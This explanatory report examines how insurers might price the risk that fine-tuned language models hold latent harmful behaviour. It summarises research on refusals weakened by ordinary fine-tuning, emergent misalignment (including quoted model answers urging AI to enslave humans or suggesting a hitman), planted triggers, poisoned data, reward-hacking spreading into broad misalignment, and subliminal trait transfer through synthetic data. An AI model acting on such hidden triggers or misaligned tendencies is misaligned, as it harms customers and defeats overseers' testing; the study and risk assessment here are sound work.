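# Insuring fine-tuned language models against hidden misbehaviour

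## Fine-tuned models and the basics of insurance

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A *model provider* such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic trains a general-purpose *base model* and supplies it to customers. Some customers then train it further on a smaller dataset for a specific use, such as answering a bank's customers or reading contracts. This further training is called *fine-tuning*, and the company that puts the resulting model to use is the *deployer*.

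Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects that the new data never mentioned, and ordinary tests can miss the change. If the model then gives a borrower ruinous advice or libels somebody, the deployer may have to pay, and will want to know whether its insurer will cover the cost. The insurer has to price the risk of behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

### How a company fine-tunes a model

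The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The company collects examples that each pair a prompt with the answer it wants. Google Cloud describes training as adjusting the weights to shrink the gap between the model's predictions and those answers. For a prompt x and a wanted answer made of pieces y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers the sum −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), which is small when the model gives a high probability to every piece of the answer.

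Fine-tuning a model takes little data and few steps. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. The customer uploads a file, picks a base model, leaves the settings at their defaults and gets back a tuned model ready for use. Evaluating the tuned model is optional, and Google's sample code measures only fluency.

Changing every weight in a large model is expensive, so companies often train a small add-on instead. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the original weights stay fixed and training adjusts only an *adapter*, a pair of thin matrices whose product the software adds to a layer's weights. A layer of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, and a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes LoRA as cheaper and full fine-tuning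 as potentially higher in quality. A small adapter does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. According to Lorica's *What I learned from companies training their own models* (2026), the legal and news publisher Thomson Reuters began with LoRA, and its models improved at the target tasks while their other abilities got worse.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the company supplies prompts and a grader rather than ideal answers. The grader may be code or another model. The model being trained produces several answers to each prompt, the grader scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025), an announcement from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends the method to developers who have only a small set of prompts. The model's behaviour depends heavily on the grader. If a lender's grader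 rewards answers that close a sale, training will favour those answers even when they are dishonest.

A model can also write the training examples, which are then called *synthetic data*. Microsoft offers a service that turns a customer's uploaded documents into training examples, and Google Cloud supports distillation, in which a smaller "student" model trains on the outputs of a larger "teacher". A deployer that uses either service may never read most of its model's training data.

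Two other ways of adapting a model do not change its weights. A company can write instructions that go in front of every question (prompting), or it can connect the model to its documents, so that software looks up relevant passages and adds them to the question (retrieval-augmented generation). AWS suggests prompting where answers need a better tone or format, retrieval where the model lacks knowledge of a field, and fine-tuning where it must take on new behaviour consistently. For an insurer, the methods differ partly in how easily faults can be repaired. A deployer can delete a bad instruction or withdraw a wrong document and know exactly what it has removed. Finding and removing one learned fault from the weights is much harder, and the usual remedy is to go back to an earlier version of the model.

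Companies accept this because gentler methods sometimes fail. Lorica reports that C3 AI, a business-software company, got an 11% pass rate on its internal coding test with retrieval alone. With agents and tools added, leading models reached about 60% but took roughly two minutes per answer. Companies also differ widely in how much effort they put into fine-tuning. After its LoRA experiments, Thomson Reuters trained an open model on 200 billion tokens (pieces of text) in a two-year project that its technology chief says cost about $40 million. An underwriter could see "fine-tuned" both on that application and on one from a company that used 300 examples.

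### Which models customers can still fine-tune

Many of the best-known models are closed, meaning the provider keeps the weights and customers send requests to its servers. Customers can fine-tune a closed model only if the provider lets them, and the number of closed models they can fine-tune is shrinking.

OpenAI is shutting down its own fine-tuning service. According to *Deprecations*, its list of retired products, organisations that had never fine-tuned lost access on 7 May 2026, those with no recent use of a fine-tuned model lost it on 2 July, and active customers can start new training only until 6 January 2027. The models on offer were already old. A user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* pointed out that supervised fine-tuning covered only the GPT-4.1 family and reinforcement fine-tuning only o4-mini, whereas OpenAI now names GPT-5.6 models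 as replacements for much of its older range. Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, allows somewhat more. It lists reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, by invitation only, and has extended the training of two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, for existing customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*).

AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, whose identifier carries a date in March 2024. Google offers fine-tuning for a more recent model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and its *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains the process to beginners. Google has since released a newer generation, with Gemini 4 Neon becoming generally available on 18 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

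Open-weight models offer a way round these limits, because anyone can download their weights. Gillin (2026) explains in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that customers can run, customise and fine-tune them, although the makers may keep the training data and source code private and some licences restrict commercial use. Cloud companies will do the training for a fee. AWS has announced supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning for a 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba (*SageMaker AI now supports serverless model customization for Qwen3.6*, 2026) and reinforcement fine-tuning for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss (*Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models*, 2026).

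Gillin cites figures from Vercel, whose gateway passes developers' requests to many models. Open-weight models' share of that traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Vercel's customers may not be typical, and the figure counts every kind of use, so it is weak evidence of how many companies fine-tune. But the rise suggests that a growing share of the models underwriters assess will be ones the deployer was free to alter.

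An insurer benefits when a deployer holds the model's weights, because the deployer can keep the same version for as long as it likes and let a tester examine the model's internals. The drawback is that the deployer lacks the filters and usage records a provider would have kept, unless it builds its own.

### Latent behaviour

A *latent behaviour* is a harmful tendency that a model has but has not yet shown in testing or use. Its *trigger* is the feature of the input or setting that brings it out, which might be a phrase, a date or the format of a request. For example, a lender's assistant might answer every test question about mortgages correctly, but advise applicants to hide their debts whenever another program asks it to reply in a structured data format. There would be no record of this behaviour until someone sent such a request.

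Hidden misbehaviour differs from ordinary error, data drift and deliberate misuse. All language models sometimes state falsehoods, and because these occur at some rate in everyday use, a large enough test will find them. No hidden trigger is needed to explain why Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline then had to honour. Data drift happens when the world changes but the model does not. For example, customers start asking about a new tax, and answers that used to be right become wrong. In deliberate misuse, the bad intent comes from a person, who might write prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

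*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for an AI insurance market, divides failures along similar lines. Its lead author works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in such a market. The report puts invented facts and drift under reliability, the pursuit of goals that the developer or customer never intended under alignment, and attacks under security. Latent behaviour can fall under any of the three. It may arise by accident in training, but an attacker can also plant it by adding poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data, and drift can introduce a trigger that the testers never tried. The deployer and insurer may dispute the cause, since some policies pay only if an outsider attacked the system.

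### Expected loss and what upsets it

Insurers start from expected loss, the average cost of a risk over many years or many similar customers:

expected loss = frequency × severity × exposure

*Frequency* is how often losses occur per unit of use, *severity* is how much each loss costs, and *exposure* is how much use the policy covers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lender's assistant handles 200,000 conversations a year, that one in 20,000 leads to a loss, and that the average loss is $3,000. The insurer should expect ten losses a year, totalling $30,000. It will charge more than that because it has expenses, wants a profit and must hold capital against bad years.

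The same assistant might also have a latent behaviour that the insurer doesn't know about, with a 1% chance of surfacing during the year and a cost of $5 million if it does. That would add $50,000 to the expected loss, bringing the true figure to $80,000. But in 99 years out of 100, the claims record would look the same as it would without the behaviour.

The calculation also assumes that the insurer can tell its customers apart. Suppose two deployers look alike on paper, but one has an expected loss of $10,000 and the other $50,000. If the insurer charges both $30,000, the safer one may well find the price too high and go without insurance, leaving the insurer with $30,000 to cover an expected loss of $50,000. This is *adverse selection*, the tendency of the worst risks to buy the most insurance when the insurer cannot distinguish them from better ones.

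Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, saw signs of adverse selection in a survey of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance across six countries. Companies that used generative AI heavily, or had already suffered serious failures with it, were more interested in cover than the rest. This is weak evidence, because a company that uses more AI has more to insure, and an insurer can ask about past failures. Adverse selection does damage when applicants know things about their risk that insurers don't, and an applicant may know no more than the insurer about a latent behaviour.

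*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take less care once insurance covers a loss. An insured deployer might skip retesting a model after a new round of training. Insurers counter this partly with a deductible, the initial amount of each loss that the policyholder must pay.

*Accumulation risk* is the chance that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. Insurers can pool a thousand unconnected risks because those risks rarely produce losses at the same time. Models fine-tuned from the same base model are connected, since a flaw in the base model may pass to all of them. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold over 80% of the business market for access to base models.

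### The parties and the policies

A deployer usually looks for cover through a *broker*, who acts for the buyer, presents the risk to the market and compares offers. The *insurer* takes on the risk in return for a premium. *Underwriting* is deciding whether to insure a risk, on what terms and at what price. In new or specialised fields, the insurer often delegates this to a *managing general agent* (MGA), a firm that has technical knowledge the insurer lacks and authority to commit the insurer to a policy. A *reinsurer* insures insurers, covering part of their losses on a whole class of business or on a single large risk. An MGA may therefore examine a fine-tuned model while the insurer and its reinsurers pay if the model fails.

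First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, while liability cover pays when somebody else makes a claim against the policyholder. Four common policies might apply.

| Policy | What it usually covers | How a fine-tuned model might lead to a claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General liability | Bodily injury, property damage and personal injury arising from a company's operations or products | A shop's assistant tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure them |
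| Professional liability (also "errors and omissions" or "professional indemnity") | Mistakes and negligence in professional services | An accountancy firm's model gives clients wrong tax advice |
| Cyber | Data breaches, ransomware, network outages and the cost of dealing with them | A model repeats private customer records from its fine-tuning data |
| Directors' and officers' liability | Claims that managers ran the company badly or misled investors | Shareholders sue over a public assurance that the model was safe |

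Insurers wrote most of these policies without language models in mind, and some have started to exclude AI from them.

### Why fine-tuned models are hard to insure

A motor insurer prices a new driver from the records of millions of others, but an insurer of a fine-tuned model has no comparable records. The model usually has no claims history, and hardly any two companies use the same combination of base model, dataset, training settings, instructions, filters and human checks. Another company's experience with the same base model is therefore a poor guide to how often this one will fail. Even so, a flaw in the shared base model could make both models fail on the same day.

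The model may also change during the policy, which usually lasts a year. In an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, 47% said their company had replaced the model inside a working AI system in the past 12 months (Marshall, 2026, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*). The deployer does not always have a choice. On 22 April 2026, OpenAI gave notice that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano would stop working on 23 October. A company that had bought a year's cover in January, based on tests of such a model, would have to switch models before the policy ended. Trout and colleagues argue that a single assessment at the start is unlikely to stay accurate for the life of a policy. Even if most replacements do no harm, the insurer cannot tell which ones do unless somebody tests again.

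*When chatbots go off-script*, an article by Sellers in the trade publication *Insurance Business*, begins with *emergent misalignment* and treats it as a question for underwriters. Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour across many subjects that appears after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow one. Some of the article's evidence is irrelevant. Sellers lists public embarrassments such as Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users coaxed into racist tirades in 2016, but that was misuse, and the article does not link any of the others to a customer's fine-tuning.

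Sellers also raises a good question about what counts as an "occurrence", the event that brings a liability policy into play, when misbehaviour can lie dormant until a particular phrase triggers it. Suppose a training run in March leaves a model with a latent behaviour, the trigger first arrives in September, and forty customers have lost money by October. The policy wording will determine whether the insurer owes for one loss or forty and, if the policy renewed in July, which year's cover pays.

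## How a company's own training data can change a model's behaviour

Fine-tuning can damage a model in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can weaken the model's refusals, so that the model helps with harmful requests it used to turn down. It can also cause emergent misalignment, in which the model gives harmful answers to harmless requests. Suppose a lender fine-tunes an assistant on its old correspondence. If the assistant's refusals weaken, it may help a fraudster forge payslips. If it becomes misaligned, it may give financially ruinous advice to a borrower who asks about missed payments.

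A model that has lost its refusals usually does harm only when somebody sets out to misuse it, whereas emergent misalignment can hurt an ordinary customer. An insurance policy may treat those losses differently. Researchers have shown that models can lose refusals after training on ordinary data, but most demonstrations of emergent misalignment start from deliberately bad data.

### Losing refusals after harmless training

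Model providers train their models to refuse requests for help with crimes, weapons and the like, but later training can undo this quite easily. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) describes fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers to 31.8% of harmful test requests, up from 5.5%. Protection against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently weakened more than protection in other areas, which is a concern for a bank.

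He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, asked whether a few examples caused most of the damage. They searched the Alpaca dataset for harmless examples that Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, represented internally much as it did harmful ones. After training on the 100 closest matches, the model gave fully harmful answers to 71% of 520 harmful requests, up from none before. Training on 100 openly harmful examples was no more damaging, with a rate of 66%.

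No company would pick its data that way, and the model is long out of date. Picking 100 examples at random is closer to business practice. The result then averaged 13% over five runs, with a standard deviation of nearly nine percentage points, so two companies following the same procedure could end up with noticeably different models.

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in three somewhat newer small models, which they fine-tuned on 10,000 examples from Alpaca or from Dolly, a similar public collection. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests in the DirectHarm4 benchmark that each model answered harmfully. The "filtered" columns give the results when they removed the 20% of examples that their method rated riskiest before fine-tuning.

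| Model | Before fine-tuning | Alpaca | Alpaca, filtered | Dolly | Dolly, filtered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.75 | 23.75 | 14.25 | 79.00 | 60.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.00 | 61.75 | 32.50 | 80.50 | 47.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.50 | 61.75 | 26.75 | 78.50 | 51.25 |

A company applying for insurance would probably describe each of these runs the same way, as a small open model trained on 10,000 general-purpose examples with nothing harmful in the data, even though the outcomes ranged from 24% to 80%.

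Zhang and colleagues also looked into why this happens. They recorded the activity inside Llama 3 8B and found one direction that separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and another that separated compliant answers from refusals. After harmless fine-tuning, the activity still clearly separated the two kinds of request, but it had shifted much more along the second direction, towards compliance. The model still distinguishes harmful requests but is now more inclined to answer them. It could therefore pass a test that asks it to label requests as safe or unsafe, yet still answer the unsafe ones.

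Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed the weights instead. They trained a copy of a model on harmful answers and took the change in its weights as a "danger direction", V. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θₜ for the weights after t steps of ordinary fine-tuning, then the drift towards danger is

p(t) = (θₜ − θ₀) · V / ‖V‖

Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 Dolly examples raised p(t), a measure of the model's drift, from 0 to about 6, while its safety score, assigned by an automatic rater, fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score fell below 1. The model's safety seems to decline little until drift reaches a certain level, then drop sharply. If larger models behave the same way, a model that passes its safety tests after one round of fine-tuning may fail them after only a little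 more drift in the next.

The size of the loss also depends on what the harmless examples teach. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage, and that training did more damage when it taught a model to answer harmless prompts it would have refused before. Some legitimate businesses may have many such prompts. A bank's fraud team, for instance, might want an assistant that explains how scams work.

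### The insecure-code experiment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the main study of emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code containing a security hole, without warning or comment. As expected, the fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

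The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values, and incoherent answers did not count. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. In some, the model said that AI should enslave humans. In another, it advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman.

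Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce similar behaviour, and neither did training a model to stop refusing harmful requests. The most informative control kept the insecure code but changed the users' messages to ask for vulnerable code, for example for teaching, and this did not produce the behaviour either. Insecure code alone was evidently not enough, and it mattered that the assistant covertly gave it to users who had not asked for it.

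The rate of misaligned answers ranged from close to zero in weaker models to about 50% in GPT-4.1, which some OpenAI customers can still fine-tune. It also depended on the form of the question. GPT-4o's rate rose when Betley and colleagues asked for answers in JSON, a structured data format, or inside a Python template. The Python template even brought out misaligned answers in models that had shown none in plain conversation. Many business systems routinely request JSON from models, so a tester who only chats with the model could miss misaligned answers that appear in that format. The team also produced models that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared.

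The *Nature* paper also compared the two hazards. It found that models trained on insecure code generally kept refusing harmful requests, while models trained to drop their refusals did not become broadly malicious. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Their insecure-code GPT-4o refused 98.1% of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for the GPT-4o they trained on secure code, so a deployer that tested only for refusals would have passed it. On a test of deception, however, where a higher score is better, the insecure-code model scored 26.9% and the secure-code model scored 50.0%.

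### Why narrow training might spread

Betley and colleagues suspect that a model picks up the apparent intent behind its training examples. Training on the answers of an assistant that secretly sabotages its users would then strengthen whatever internal features produce that kind of character in every subject. They cite later work that found a "toxic persona" feature inside models. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on questions unrelated to coding.

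One of *Nature*'s referees, unconvinced by the paper, points out in its *Peer Review File* that earlier research had already found a single internal direction controlling refusals, so it is unsurprising that a narrow dataset can undo safety training in general. That explanation fits the first hazard well but fits emergent misalignment badly, because the insecure-code models continued to refuse. The referee's objection to the teaching control is harder to answer. A message that mentions a security class gives the model a strong, harmless cue, and that cue alone might confine the bad behaviour to such messages. The control experiment does not show whether the model is responding to the cue or inferring somebody's intent.

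A third possibility is that unusual training erodes the effects of the provider's safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models that were best aligned at the start lost the most alignment during insecure-code training. But their appendix adds that starting alignment did not predict how much more harm insecure code did than secure code, so the pattern may only show that well-aligned models have more to lose from any fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues argue that erosion is not the full explanation, because the effect also appeared in a version of Alibaba's Qwen coding model that had never had safety training. However, they had to embed their questions in the code of a web application to get usable answers from that model, and they warn that this makes it harder to separate the trained behaviour from anything broader.

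The dispute affects what an underwriter should look for. If intent spreads from the training examples, the underwriter should examine how the assistant behaves in them. If erosion is the cause, heavy fine-tuning on any unusual material is a warning sign.

### How likely it is in ordinary business use

The sceptical referee pointed out that hardly any company would train a customer-facing model on 6,000 pieces of sabotaged code. The experiments had not covered the more realistic case, a dataset in which a small share of the examples are bad by accident. The published paper partly answers this by citing follow-up work in which at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared. That is reassuring about stray errors in code, but the threshold may differ for other kinds of data, such as bad financial advice.

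The choice of questions also made the original result look stronger. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the first team picked the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 20% on those questions, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The referee noted that every model except GPT-4o had a rate of around 3% or less on the 48 questions.

To measure how common the effect is, Schreiber and Goldstein took 12 open-weight models, with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters, and trained one version of each on secure code and another on insecure code. In nearly every case they repeated the training with a different random seed. Each version completed 240 unfinished sentences three times. They counted a model as misaligned only if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the one trained on secure code.

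Of the 12 models, only DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B showed the effect in both runs. Three more showed it in one of the two. Across 13 models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between size and severity was 0.67, but Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that a few very large models or differences between model families could account for that figure. Most companies that fine-tune an open model probably choose a smaller one, such as the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that AWS now trains for customers, and on this evidence they face less risk.

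Model size offered much less protection when the training data was reckless medical advice, and all 12 models became misaligned on the same test. This is partly because the test asks about safety and harm, which is close to what the medical data taught, so some of the misalignment was trained directly rather than emergent. A clinic's insurer would pay for the resulting harm in either case.

Harmless data can produce a little of the effect too. In *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 harmless conversations in which the assistant expressed unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture. Of the model's 918 coherent answers to the original eight questions, 54 (5.9%) counted as misaligned. Fine-tuning on a second harmless dataset, of correct answers on themes such as manure and stool samples, produced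 47 misaligned answers out of 1,039 (4.5%).

Schreiber and Goldstein found no effect in the same model after insecure-code training, but they measured something different. They subtracted the harm done by ordinary fine-tuning to isolate the effect of the insecure code, while Gupta and colleagues counted every misaligned answer. The subtraction is right for the scientific question, but an insurer needs the total, because an injured customer can claim whether or not a model with ordinary fine-tuning would have given the same advice.

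In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how robust emergent misalignment is. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. The first round made the model misaligned, and about 40 sound examples then seemed to cure it so well that the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could make the "cured" model misaligned again. A deployer's quick repair may therefore seem to work because of something as trivial as answer length. The study used one model and mainly one dataset, so it does not show that emergent misalignment is an illusion.

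On this evidence, full emergent misalignment looks unlikely when a company trains a small or medium-sized model on accurate, ordinary records. But the records may not be accurate. A lender's archive could contain years of mis-selling, written in the voice the assistant will learn to copy. Reinforcement fine-tuning is another risk. Betley and colleagues cite work in which models that learned to exploit flaws in their grading became more broadly misaligned. A grader that rewards closing a sale by any means could plausibly have a similar effect, though no one seems to have tested this.

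### Why a laboratory rate is not a claim frequency

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time after fine-tuning on medical data, 34.5% after financial data and 27.3% after sports data. The researchers wanted misaligned models to study, and such datasets are useful for this because they reliably produce misalignment. The figures measure how often models give misaligned answers after training on such data, and cannot be used to estimate how many companies train on it.

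A claim requires several further things to happen. Very roughly,

claims per conversation = a × b × c × d

where a is the chance that this company's training produced the behaviour at all, b is the share of real conversations that resemble the ones that bring it out, c is the share of harmful answers in those conversations, and d is the share of harmful answers that lead to a claim. A laboratory rate is an estimate of c alone, and for questions that customers seldom ask. Few borrowers want to know what their lender's chatbot would do as ruler of the world.

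The lender's assistant has 200,000 conversations a year. Applying the 5.9% rate directly would predict 11,800 harmful answers annually, which the lender would surely notice within days. If instead a is 2%, b is 1%, c is 5.9% and d is 1% (all invented except c), the expected number of claims is 0.024 a year, or about one every 42 years. An insurer should know that this average comes from one such lender in 50 having slightly more than one claim of this kind a year and the other 49 having none.

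Even the rate c is uncertain. With 918 answers, sampling error alone would put it between about 4.4% and 7.4% in the harmless-tastes experiment. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with a different judging model and small changes to the cut-off, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. For another model, trained on legal data, it moved from 27% to 42% depending on whether an answer scoring exactly 30 counted as misaligned. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, who developed the newer EMERGE benchmark, add in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that such rates can mix misalignment with a simple loss of ability. Two applicants' percentages are therefore comparable only if the same judge scored both with the same questions and cut-offs.

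Rates for lost refusals need a different correction. The 80% figure for Llama 3.1 is a share of harmful requests, so the insurer must also estimate how many people will make such requests. That number could be fairly large for a public chatbot but may be close to zero for an internal tool that summarises invoices.

### What raises and lowers the hazard

The content of the data matters most. For emergent misalignment, the worst material is bad advice or sabotage that the assistant presents as help, especially when it makes up most of the dataset. Refusals are more fragile, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which a small percentage of harmful examples in otherwise harmless data weakened them. It also cites work that found refusals weakened even more after training on step-by-step reasoning, which companies use to make models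 better at hard problems.

Reading the data will not reliably identify the risky examples. Zhang and colleagues pointed to open-ended questions with long answers, whereas He and colleagues found that lists, bullet points and maths problems were over-represented. Each team ranked examples by its own method, and such rankings can pick up artefacts. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* notes that one common approach favours short answers unless researchers correct for it. Standard toxicity filters are little help because the risky examples contain nothing toxic. The specialised filter in *DataShield* does better, but as the table shows, Llama 3 trained on filtered Dolly data still answered 60% of the harmful requests, nearly five times the original rate.

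Mixing examples of proper refusals into the training data also helps, but it doesn't fully undo the damage. In the 2023 experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuning on the Alpaca data alone raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 500 refusal examples added, the rate was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%.

The training settings also matter. The *learning rate* controls how far the weights move at each step, and the *batch size* is the number of examples the software averages over before each step. The same 2023 experiments found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. For emergent misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task, and the gap in alignment between it and a matching model trained on secure code shrank by 76.5%. Lowering the learning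 rate is an attractive safeguard because it works even when the provider offers customers little control over training. A deployer that accepts every default, as Google's service allows, does not get this benefit.

*Early stopping* means ending training before the last planned step. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models every few steps and looked for the latest copy that was no worse aligned than its twin. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and was still well behaved, but its alignment then fell sharply. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the team found a safe copy that had learned at least 90% of the task.

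Betley and colleagues, by contrast, had doubted that simple early stopping would work, because in their experiments on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, performance on the coding task kept improving after misalignment had begun to show. Both teams saw the model start learning the task before it became misaligned, and they differ mainly over whether stopping at that point sacrifices too much task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein tested far more models, which counts in their favour, and a deployer may well accept losing a few points of performance.

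Early stopping has serious limits. With the medical data, misalignment set in so early that no copy was both safe and at least 90% trained, so the method fails where bad advice could do the most harm. "Safe" also meant only that a statistical test on 720 answers per model found no significant difference. If a model gave a harmful answer once in a thousand times, there would be a roughly even chance that 720 answers contained none, while the lender with 200,000 conversations could expect 200 harmful answers. Stopping early may also hide a tendency without removing it. When Schreiber and Goldstein tried adversarial prompts on the early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B, it behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version.

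## Traits passed on by synthetic data and behaviour that stays hidden in tests

Synthetic data can pass on a trait of the model that generated it even when readers find no sign of that trait in the text. Researchers call this *subliminal learning*. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported it in 2025 and published a later version of their paper in *Nature* in 2026. By contrast, anyone who reads a dataset of sabotaged code or reckless medical advice can see what is wrong with it.

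### How a trait passes through unrelated data

As in distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original procedure. They told the teacher that it loved cats, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that wasn't purely numbers in the right format and kept 10,000 of the rest. The student, a fresh copy of the same base model, trained on those lists without the instruction about cats. The researchers then asked it about its favourite animal in 50 wordings, 100 times each. Students trained this way often named cats far more frequently than the base model did.

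The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student whose weights could all change named the cat 3% of the time, while one trained with only the smallest possible LoRA adapter did so 87% of the time. The team reported each set-up's result at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so 87% is closer to a worst case than to a typical result. Still, many companies train small adapters.

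Nief and colleagues found subliminal learning weak in both very small and very large LoRA adapters, and concluded that it was a quirk of LoRA. Feng and colleagues found that the weakness in small adapters went away once they tuned the learning rate for each size, and that full fine-tuning also passes on the trait, given far more data. They also tested penalties that hold a model close to its starting weights, which other researchers have proposed as a defence against emergent misalignment. The penalties made subliminal learning stronger, so a deployer who uses them against emergent misalignment could increase this other risk.

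In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits more relevant to insurers than a fondness for cats. They steered a teacher model into cheating at a computer chess game, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a student model on them. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, against 10.9% for the base model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with men's names, so the trigger had been passed on with the behaviour.

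In both cases the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next pieces of text. A buyer of finished text would not receive these probabilities. In a third experiment, however, the student learned from text alone. A teacher trained to count letters answered 11,000 unrelated everyday instructions, and after a student was trained on those answers, its score at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%.

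Subliminal learning is also unreliable. Africa and Mani (2026) left it out of their experiments in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a UK AI Security Institute study, because they could not produce it consistently across models and datasets. A model trained on synthetic data will not necessarily inherit every trait of its teacher.

### Whether teacher and student must share a base model

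Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Their theory explains why a shared base would matter. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, the teacher's trait comes from a small change Δ_T, and training on the teacher's outputs changes the student by Δ_S. Under suitable conditions,

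Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0

Imitating the teacher on any subject tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's, and never directly away from them. If the student has a different base model from the teacher, the same weights have different functions, so the argument doesn't apply.

Some later work supports this condition. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo models on numbers from Qwen teachers and Qwen models on numbers from OLMo teachers, and no preference passed in either direction. However, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials on small models and found that transfer is much stronger when teacher and student share a base, but can happen when they don't. The table gives their results for number lists. A run counts as a transfer if the student's preference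 for the animal exceeded that of every control student. The rises are in percentage points and cover only those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs with transfer | Median rise | Largest rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
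| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Most of these models had 160 million parameters, far fewer than a model a business would use, and the strongest transfers between different models often followed training so long that it damaged the student's language. When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and sharing a base gave no consistent advantage. A company that runs both models itself can use this method.

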